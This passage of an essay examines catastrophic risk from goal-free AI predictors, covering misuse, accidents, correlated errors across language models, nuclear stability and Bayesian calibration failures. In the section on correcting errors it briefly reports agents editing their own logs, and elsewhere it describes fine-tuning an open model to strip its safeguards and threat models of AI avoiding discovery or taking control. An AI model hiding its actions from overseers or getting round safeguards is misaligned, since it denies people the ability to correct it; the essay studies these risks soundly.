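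Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. In *Which Future?* (2026), the scientist Michael Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though doing so took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering is now bringing world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

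### The argument in steps

The case for this view can be put as five premises and a conclusion.

1. There are ways to kill millions of people, or to take power permanently, that few or no people can use today.
2. A capable goal-free system could enable many more people to use them.
3. Some of those people would want to.
4. Laws, police and other defences would not stop all of them in time.
5. An AI system does not acquire a goal just because someone uses it to pursue one.
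6. Therefore, an AI system without goals could make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

The first four premises are empirical, and the fifth depends on how one defines a goal. It is hard to deny that all five could be true together, so the practical question is how likely they are.

The best-supported part of this view is that some people want to cause mass death. Nielsen's essay on artificial superintelligence, *ASI existential risk* (2025), describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and according to one historian, police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. Aum had money, scientists and the will to kill, but it was unable to cause mass death, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people.

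Nobody has yet found a way to kill most of humanity that takes few resources. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, and several who had been working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned the work.

Uplift studies test whether AI makes such weapons easier to build. The broader idea that technology keeps giving small groups more destructive power has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. His complaint is fair about the past, but a trend in older weapons would be a poor guide to the effects of a technology that could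 supply expertise in all of them.

### Is this only the old problem of dual-use technology?

People have long lived with dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. AI Impacts notes that many technologies speed up technological progress and that AI may be no worse than the others. Nielsen accepts that his underlying concern is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, whatever its source.

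Catastrophe can happen without an AI system that has goals, even if the danger is not new. A hydrogen bomb has no goals but is still dangerous. The novelty of AI matters more for how much attention the danger deserves. A single system could help with biology, hacking and propaganda, and copying it would cost almost nothing, whereas every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material. Nielsen also thinks superintelligence might quickly uncover dangerous technologies that people would otherwise take centuries to find.

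AI should speed up defences too, since researchers could use the same predictor to design vaccines. Nielsen replies that a new threat often needs a response from the whole of society, and institutions change more slowly than technology. A vaccine design does not protect anyone until factories have made the vaccine and people have agreed to take it.

### Could people recover from misuse?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer gives reasons to think humanity would survive. His team looked for ways an AI could cause extinction and concluded that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to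 killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and avoid discovery, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. A person using a goal-free AI could supply the objective and recruit the helpers. Continuing after the collapse would be much harder, because that person would still need food and electricity and might well die in any plague they had released. Extinction through misuse therefore looks difficult.

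If 800,000 people out of eight billion survived, the species might recover, but almost everyone alive today would be dead. Nielsen grants that people usually fix the problems a new technology causes, as they did when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals behind the ozone hole. But that treaty took years to negotiate, and there might not be that much time to respond to a fast-spreading plague.

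Humanity could survive and still fall under a permanent dictatorship. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) treats the concentration of power among strong actors as a separate kind of catastrophic risk. Existential Risk Observatory's response to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argued that an AI that had taken control would have no need to hurry. The same would be true of a ruling group whose control was equally secure. But a goal-free predictor could only tell rulers which officers were likely to rebel. The rulers would still need other people to make the arrests, and those people could refuse.

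### Would solving alignment solve misuse?

Alignment means making AI systems do what people want. Whether it also prevents misuse, as some people expect, depends on whose wishes the system follows. A system that follows its user's wishes will help a terrorist as well as it helps anyone else. Amodei begins his discussion of misuse by supposing that AI going rogue is no longer a worry and that anyone can rent an obedient AI genius, which would include a disturbed loner.

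Developers can instead train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but this works only if every copy keeps refusing. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available language model far more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents.

Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences from the Arc Institute, is a closer comparison for a goal-free system, because it models genomes rather than acting as an assistant. Its makers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from its training data, so it is very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But they released the model and its training code openly, and warned that further training might get around the precaution. Gene therapy companies have good reason to do such training, since they need viruses that can enter human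 cells.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by human users. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, and they call for good governance alongside technical safeguards. They are writing about future AI agents. A system with no goals has none to align, so preventing its misuse depends even more on filters and on who has access.

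Nielsen goes further and calls a powerful, stably aligned AI system an oxymoron. He compares alignment to making matches safe. People control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire codes. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these by 2014. The comparison fits models that anyone can download, but it fits less well when a company keeps the only copy on its own computers, because the company can check each question and ban users who ask for help with weapons.

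### Why the two dangers do not compete

This argument does not show that AI systems with goals of their own are less dangerous. Nielsen thinks a superintelligence could go rogue, and he complains that readers have taken him to deny it. He treats loss of control as a special case of too much destructive power in the world. If people can cause a catastrophe with a goal-free system, then goals in the AI are not necessary for catastrophe, but they may still be enough to cause one. Developers who can build a goal-free system powerful enough for the worst kinds of misuse could probably also build an equally powerful agent.

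The two dangers also call for partly different defences. A laboratory could keep a system without goals away from terrorists by securing it and vetting its users. If the system had goals, the security measures would also have to contain the system itself. And if the vetted users wanted power for themselves, the same measures would help them, because nobody else could use the system to oppose them.

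## The view that error and dependence are enough

A third view, unlike the misuse argument, doesn't assume that somebody wants to do harm or take power. On this view, honest mistakes could cause a catastrophe if enough people relied on the same predictor. Accurate predictions could also cause one by putting well-meaning people in a dangerous position.

### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, is the classic account of disasters that nobody intends. Perrow argued that major accidents are hard to avoid in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another outside the normal sequence of work, so operators cannot foresee what one failure will do. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between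 two items" (Perrow, quoted in *When accidents are normal*). In such systems, small failures that are harmless alone can combine faster than anyone can work out what is happening.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. Princeton University Press's summary of the book gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

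A predictor could make systems more tightly coupled by removing slack. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* reports on interviews about AI in health care. Participants described clinics that reorganise around AI that can read a scan in seconds, while the patient is still in the room. Results used to take weeks, which was inconvenient but gave staff time to notice a problem. Participants worried that a failure could now spread quickly through a whole course of care, and that a hospital could not simply swap in another AI system.

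Perrow is too pessimistic if he means that such accidents are inevitable. Aircraft carrier crews run very dangerous operations with few disasters, and Perrow himself thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. His theory is better at explaining how a disaster can happen without anyone intending it than at predicting how often disasters will happen. Most of the accidents he studied also happened at a single plant, whereas a failure that killed millions would have to spread or happen in many places at once.

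### Structural and accumulative risk

People often sort the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a system malfunctions or a person misuses it. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes the incentives and circumstances that people act under. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one account, which historians still debate, Europe's railways helped turn a crisis into a general war without malfunctioning or being misused, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

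Changing one person's behaviour may do little about this kind of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake and that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

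In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar thinking to existential risk. The paper contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines that by 2040, deepfakes, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have made the world fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow.

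The scenario involves no superintelligence, but it is a poor example of catastrophe without harmful purpose, because somebody launches the cyberattack and propagandists and criminals do much of the earlier damage. A faulty forecast that led operators to shut down the grids would fit the third view better.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

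### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a thousand hospitals each use a predictor to set drug doses, and each predictor gives dangerously wrong answers on 1 per cent of days. If the predictors fail independently, about ten hospitals get dangerously wrong answers on any given day. The number varies, but it would exceed 30 less than once in 10,000 years.

If the hospitals all use the same predictor, they fail together on 1 per cent of days, or three or four times a year. The average is still ten failures a day, but on the worst days all thousand hospitals fail, a hundred times as many as on a usual day under independence. Ten failing hospitals can send patients elsewhere and borrow staff, but they can't do this when every other hospital is failing too.

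Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure how far errors go together by their correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If *n* predictors have an average correlation of ρ, their errors average out only as well as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent predictors. For a thousand hospitals and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about five.

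Researchers call widespread use of the same model algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single variety of crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Patients as a whole could therefore be less safe if every hospital chose the most accurate predictor, even if each hospital was right to choose it.

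### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Buying predictors from different companies would solve the problem if they made different mistakes, but today's language models often make the same ones.

In the newest study, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana gave true and false claims to 15 openly available models from five families. On average, two models both accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

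Choosing models from different families barely helped. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the activity, the share rose slightly.

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors adds 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8, raising the total to 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 still leaves 8.2 per cent, because much of the overlap comes from how often each model is wrong.

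More accurate models make fewer errors, but their errors are more likely to coincide. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much weaker models, so a weaker model may be a more useful check than a second strong one.

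*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random.

Averages over pairs of models can also hide how often all the models fail together. For example, three models might each answer four questions. In one case, all three get the first question wrong, and each gets a different one of the other three wrong on its own. In another, all three get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the others wrong. Every model is wrong twice and every pair is wrong together once in both cases, but all three fail on the same question only in the first. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved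 the general point and tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, while an estimate from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed figure represents only 17 problems, and the answer key could be wrong for some of them, which would make every model look wrong at once.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the imaginary predictor. Spiro asked three older models for the probabilities of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier work. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

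Deciding what counts as a shared error is harder than it appears from these figures. Models may fail the same question because it is hard, just as students can all fail the hardest question in an exam without copying. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less than expected. But Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models would look like a hard question.

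*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring each item's difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about it. Nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Differences in difficulty explained only 7 per cent of the accuracy that the group lost through shared errors. The answers counted as correct were the majority opinions of the 100 people, so the models may have been right on some items where they were marked wrong.

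The thousand hospitals all fail together whether their predictors are too alike or the question is too hard for any of them. The remedy depends on the cause, because a more varied set of models helps only when the predictors are too alike. Even then, the help may be modest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how differently they produced their text. Groups of five chosen for variety gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

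None of the models in these studies was free of goals, and training on human approval may account for some of their shared errors. A goal-free design would not necessarily avoid such errors. If trained perfectly, two copies of LawZero's predictor with the same prior and data would give identical answers, because both would match the same posterior. If none of the theories they could consider were true, both might be confidently wrong, and comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

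### When accurate predictions are dangerous

Even a predictor that was never wrong could make nuclear war more likely, as in Bostrom's example of easily tracked submarines. According to RAND's 2018 press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, the certainty of retaliation kept an uneasy peace in the Cold War by giving both superpowers less reason to escalate. That certainty depends largely on weapons the enemy can't find, such as submarines and mobile missile launchers.

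Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its rival must find all ten to escape retaliation. If the rival has an independent 50 per cent chance of locating each one, its chance of finding them all is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If a better predictor raises the chance for each submarine to 95 per cent, the chance of finding all ten rises to 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Both sides would then have much more reason to strike first in a crisis.

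Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) has two main examples: AI for tracking and targeting, and AI as a trusted adviser on whether to escalate. The abstract, which OODA Loop quotes, warns that AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040 even if technical progress is modest, partly because of what adversaries may believe it can do. A government that thinks its submarines are exposed has the same reason to fire early whether or not it is right.

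A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this case to illustrate structural risk. They pointed out that even governments with purely defensive aims would feel the pressure to strike, and that the war itself might not involve AI. They also said it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was. SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) surveys technical, organisational and policy measures that might reduce such risks.

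Better predictions could also make war less likely. A version of the RAND announcement on Space War says that more accurate intelligence might improve stability, presumably because a government that can see its rival isn't preparing to attack has less to fear. A country could also respond to better tracking by building more submarines or quieter ones, and its rival would still have to destroy them all almost simultaneously. The argument shows how accurate predictions could lead to catastrophe, but not how likely that is.

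The case involves some deliberate harm, because leaders who launched a nuclear strike would be choosing to kill millions of people. But they would do it to protect their own country, without wanting to start a war, and the predictor would have no preference either way.

### Would people correct the errors in time?

A strong objection to the third view is that a predictor without goals does not try to hide its errors. OpenAI's agents tried to edit their logs in July 2026, but a mistaken drug dose stays in the record until somebody finds it. When patients fall ill, doctors look for the cause and stop following the predictor, which ends the harm. Errors that many hospitals share are in some ways easier to deal with, because a thousand hospitals failing on the same morning are hard to miss and one correction fixes them all. The objection is probably right about the great majority of errors.

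But correction takes time. Suppose a vaccination programme reaches ten million people a day. If the vaccine has a harmful effect that appears within a week, about 70 million people will have received it before doctors notice. If the effect takes two years to appear, the programme will have reached nearly everyone on Earth. Trials give regulators time to find harm before a rollout, but a six-month trial can't reveal a two-year effect. Regulators will also be more tempted to shorten trials as a predictor's record improves.

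Correcting an error also requires a check that doesn't share it. Suppose a predictor misses one hazard in a hundred, and three independent reviewers each miss one in ten. One hazard in 100,000 gets past all four. If the reviewers instead consult the same predictor and accept its answer, one in a hundred gets past. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about software, where a model that tends to write a certain security flaw also tends to overlook it when testing.

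An error can also mislead people searching for the cause of the harm it led to. If a predictor wrongly rates a chemical as safe and doctors later ask it why their patients are ill, it will rate that chemical as an unlikely cause. Its answers will be consistent, so comparing them won't expose the mistake. Gorbett and colleagues found many shared errors of this kind, in which both models accepted a false claim and rejected its true opposite. The patients' illness is still evidence, but someone has to examine it without the predictor's help.

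People are the obvious independent check because they tend to make different mistakes from a computer. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) think this is plausible for doctors and language models, but warn that their mistakes become less independent when doctors defer to the model. They propose that hospitals judge an AI tool partly by whether its failures overlap with those of their staff.

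Spiro looked for such deference among forecasters on the website Metaculus and found no clear sign that language models had influenced them. But the comparison used forecasts from only a few months after ChatGPT's release, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer, unlike a doctor whose predictor is nearly always right.

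The 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* argues that people who hand over their judgements to algorithms will gradually become worse at making them, but that the species will survive the loss. That is probably true if nothing else goes wrong. The loss becomes dangerous when an algorithm makes a serious error and nobody is still skilled enough to notice.

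Finally, correcting an error requires people who are still able to do it. Few single errors could prevent that, but a nuclear war might leave nobody able to repair much, and so might the release of a deadly organism that a predictor had rated as harmless. The organism would also weaken the claim that nothing resists correction. It would multiply, spread and perhaps evolve resistance to treatment without having a goal in LawZero's sense, even though the prediction itself would not change to avoid correction.

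## Whether Bayesian predictors stay calibrated when their models are wrong

LawZero wants its predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that representing uncertainty explicitly would reduce the risk of overconfident predictions. The hope is that the predictor will be calibrated, so that about 90 per cent of the things it calls 90 per cent likely happen. Statisticians have proved that Bayesian predictors are calibrated under certain conditions, usually including that one of the hypotheses the predictor can consider is true. If none of them is true (misspecification), the predictor can become almost certain of something false, and more data can make it more certain.

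### What Bayesian updating guarantees

When data arrive, a Bayesian predictor multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80 per cent of the time, with equal prior probabilities, and ten flips give eight heads. That result is 6.9 times as likely with the biased coin, so the posterior probability of bias is 6.9/7.9, or 87 per cent. Each head adds 0.47 to the log-odds of bias, and each tail subtracts 0.92. Over thousands of flips, the log-odds increasingly favour whichever hypothesis is true.

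*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Stan, gives the simplest guarantee. If the true value is drawn from the predictor's prior and the data are generated from its model, its 90 per cent intervals will contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* describes simulations of this kind with evolutionary trees. When the priors precisely matched the simulated conditions, the average posterior probability predicted the share of inferences that were correct. With vague priors, the two could differ.

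The statistician Philip Dawid proved a more general theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, knowing everything that has happened so far. Someone picks out a set of days, such as those with a forecast near 30 per cent, using only information available before each day's weather. The forecaster must be certain that, if the set keeps growing forever, the gap between its average forecast and its proportion of rainy days will shrink to zero.

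The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, which may differ greatly from the actual weather. In a reply printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one is also coherent. To show that the forecasts will be actually calibrated, Dawid also assumes that the forecaster's model includes the process that produces the weather.

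A predictor can look calibrated overall even if its model leaves out the true process. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days overall but on 60 per cent of days that follow a rainy one. A forecaster whose model treats days as independent will end up saying 30 per cent every day. This matches the overall frequency of rain, so the forecasts look calibrated, but checking only the days after rain would show that the forecasts for those days are too low.

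Dawid found the theorem troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet the forecaster in the theorem must assign that possibility zero probability, whatever the evidence. A forecaster who notices that it rains on only 20 per cent of "30 per cent" days, and starts saying 20 instead, violates the theorem's assumptions. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like those from an outside statistical system, and modify or replace them when they clearly conflict with reality. This is good advice as long as people can survive the errors that reveal the conflict.

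Dawid's forecaster also learns every day whether the last forecast came true. According to *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a Bayesian without such feedback can expect to be calibrated only on events it regards as independent. LawZero's predictor learns from a fixed dataset and gets no feedback until the next training run. Suppose the solvents in a new family of a hundred are either all harmless or all harmful, and the predictor gives an 80 per cent chance that they are harmless. It will give each solvent an 80 per cent chance of being harmless, but the proportion that turns out to be harmless will be either 100 per cent or zero.

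### Forecasts that somebody wants to spoil

No Bayesian forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves this by making the chance of rain depend on the forecast. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) gives a simpler version in which it snows exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below 50 per cent, so snow follows every low forecast and never a high one. Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. For example, hackers who can see which networks a predictor rates as secure may attack those networks.

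Belot also proved that failures of calibration are typical in a topological sense. Two players take turns adding as many days as they like to an endless weather record. The first wants the forecasts to end up calibrated, and the second wants to prevent this. The second player can always win by contradicting the forecasts, on every turn, until the average error for either the low or the high forecasts reaches about 25 percentage points.

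In a companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) objects that Bayesians must be certain of success even at tasks contrived to make failure typical. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, replied that convergence to the truth is typical for several classes of problem, though every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which it is not. *Bayesian Humility* (2022) replied that the objection fails against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, a rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many events. These results do not show how likely failure is, because "typical" in the topological sense does not mean probable, and natural processes such as the weather are not chosen to make forecasts fail. Belot accepts that his result poses no special problem for working statisticians.

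A forecaster can also be calibrated without predicting well. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) shows that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can guarantee calibration whatever the weather. The method picks each forecast so that its error will tend to offset past errors, which Foster and Hart call "backcasting" because it involves no real prediction. Similarly, a predictor could be calibrated about new chemicals by giving each the average rate of disaster, say 1 in 10,000, but this would not help anyone find the dangerous one. Correcting past errors is also of little use if the first error kills millions of people.

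### When every available hypothesis is false

Robert Berk showed in 1966 what usually happens to the posterior when the truth is missing. It concentrates on whichever available hypothesis is closest to the truth, where distance means the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P* ‖ P) = the average, over data from the true process P*, of log [P*(data) / P(data)].

A hypothesis is far from the truth by this measure if it gives low probabilities to things that often happen. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that in many smooth models the posterior still narrows to a bell curve around the closest hypothesis, but its width may not reflect the real uncertainty.

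Two wrong hypotheses can be equally close to the truth. Suppose that a coin is fair, but a predictor considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent of the time, and starts with even odds between them. Each head adds log (0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, to the log-odds in favour of 60 per cent, and each tail subtracts the same amount. After 10,000 flips, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100, so the log-odds typically favour one hypothesis by about 40. If 5,050 flips land heads, which is unremarkable for a fair coin, the predictor's odds in favour of 60 per cent are about 4 × 10^17 to 1. In about nine runs out of ten, the predictor is more than 99 per cent sure of one of the two wrong hypotheses after 10,000 flips.

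A small error in the probability of each event can produce a very large error about their total. If a predictor has settled on a 60 per cent chance of heads for a fair coin, its error for the next flip is only ten percentage points. But it will put the probability of more than 550 heads in the next 1,000 flips at 99.9 per cent, when the true probability is about 0.07 per cent.

*Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes this problem in biology, where Bayesian inference on very large datasets can become increasingly certain of a wrong evolutionary tree when several trees are nearly equally wrong. In 2018, Yang and Zhu analysed the general problem and found the same extreme behaviour as with the coin. If one wrong model is slightly better than another, the posterior will eventually settle on the better one, but it can strongly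 favour either model long before then.

This can take many flips. Suppose the coin really lands heads 50.5 per cent of the time, which makes the 60 per cent hypothesis slightly closer to the truth. After 1,000 flips, the odds are typically thousands to one or more, but in over a third of cases they favour the worse hypothesis. After 10,000 flips they still do so in about 16 per cent of cases. That figure does not fall below 0.1 per cent until around 100,000 flips.

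A single false assumption can also make a predictor underestimate rare dangers. Suppose a predictor models the daily temperature in a chemical reactor with a normal distribution, or bell curve. It learns the average from data but uses a fixed standard deviation of 1 degree, when the real one is 3. After *n* days, its 95 per cent interval for the average extends 1.96/√*n* degrees either side of its estimate. The estimate really has a standard deviation of 3/√*n*, so the interval extends only 0.65 standard deviations each way and contains the true average about 49 per cent of the time. More data narrows the interval but doesn't raise that percentage.

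The predictions for individual days are much worse. Once the predictor has learned the average, it puts the chance of a day more than 4 degrees from that average at about 0.00006, or once in 43 years. The real chance is 0.18, which is more than once a week.

Anyone who plotted these temperatures would notice the problem within days. A false assumption that mattered only for events too rare to appear in the data would be harder to notice. Some common checks would also miss it. One generates artificial data from the model and tests whether the method recovers the values that produced them, which tests the calculations but not the model. In *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, estimates for a horsefly dataset passed such checks, but a comparison with trees predicted by the fitted model showed that the tree model was misspecified.

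### When the posterior does not settle on the least bad hypothesis

The posterior sometimes fails to concentrate on even the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) demonstrated this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* with an ordinary curve-fitting problem. They tossed a simulated coin for each data point. For heads, they chose *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to random noise around zero. For tails, they put the point at (0, 0). The right curve is the flat line *y* = 0, which was among the polynomials of up to degree 50 that the predictor could choose. The predictor's only false assumption was that the noise is the same everywhere.

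With 100 data points, the Bayesian predictor fitted a wavy curve that predicted badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct line and should have made the problem easier. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, which used many separate input variables, the posterior moved toward increasingly complicated models as the data grew. The same method worked very well when they removed the uneven noise.

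Their repair is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood, which is the probability a hypothesis gives to the data, to a power η called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. In the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. In their experiments, it did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. They say further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real data.

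Lowering the learning rate doesn't solve every problem of this kind. With η at 0.4, the predictor that saw 5,050 heads would still give odds of about 11 million to 1 for a false hypothesis. In the reactor example, setting η to 1/9 would widen the intervals for the average just enough to cover it 95 per cent of the time. But the model would still fix the spread of individual days at 1 degree, so the predictor would still rate a 4-degree day as a once-in-43-years event.

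### Neural networks far from their training data

Any practical version of a Bayesian predictor would approximate the posterior with a neural network, and networks can be badly overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. In 2019, Hein and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks, a common type whose outputs are made up of linear pieces. Far enough in almost any direction, the input reaches the last piece, where one class's lead in score over the others grows linearly with distance. If the log-odds rise from zero by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network is 73 per cent confident at distance 2 and 99.995 per cent confident at distance 20, though there is no more evidence at 20 than at 2.

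In the same year, Ovadia and colleagues tested many methods of estimating uncertainty on images and other data that they altered more and more severely. Calibration generally got worse as the data differed more from the training set, even for methods that were well calibrated on familiar data. Combining several separately trained networks helped most.

A predictor that approximates the posterior more closely can still do poorly on unfamiliar data. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used a huge amount of computing power to approximate the posteriors of modern image networks much more closely than usual. The results were better than standard training on familiar images but surprisingly poor on corrupted ones. A follow-up study found that one reason was pixels that were always black during training. The training data give no information about how much weight to put on such a pixel, so the posterior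 leaves the weight as random as it was in the prior. If noise lights up the pixel, that random weight affects the prediction. Standard training tends to shrink unused weights toward zero, which is safer here. LawZero's argument that more computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior therefore does not establish that the predictor will be more accurate in unfamiliar situations.

Bengio and colleagues recognize that a network's quick answers can be unreliable when the questions differ from the training data. Their design can average over several possible explanations before answering, which should help if at least one is roughly right.

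The way developers reward language models can also make them less calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions before its later training, which included human feedback, and less so afterwards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argued that common benchmarks encourage guessing, because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. Tests by Gorbett and colleagues in 2026 showed that agreement between current models is still not a safe guide to the truth.

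LawZero's training should not reward guessing in the same way. Under a logarithmic score, a predictor that gives 99 per cent to a false statement loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 if it had said 50 per cent. Forecasters can be calibrated on familiar kinds of events. Foster and Hart reproduce a chart covering 107,962 forecasts in which the website FiveThirtyEight gave an event a 10 per cent chance, and the events happened 9 per cent of the time. Those forecasts concerned frequent events with quick results, but nobody can collect 100,000 outcomes on the release of new organisms.

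### Choosing the option with the best score

People often use predictors to pick the best of many options, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 1,000 drug candidates are all worthless, and that a predictor's estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are unbiased, but the developer picks the candidate with the highest estimate, which is too high by about 3.2 on average. The expected overestimate would be 1.5 with ten candidates and 4.9 with a million.

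The same thing happens with estimates of danger. If 1,000 reactor designs each have a 10 per cent chance of exploding, and the errors in the predictor's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the design that looks safest will appear to have a risk of about 0.4 per cent. A company that keeps revising a design until it passes the safety check is also selecting for errors in the check, even if everyone involved is honest.

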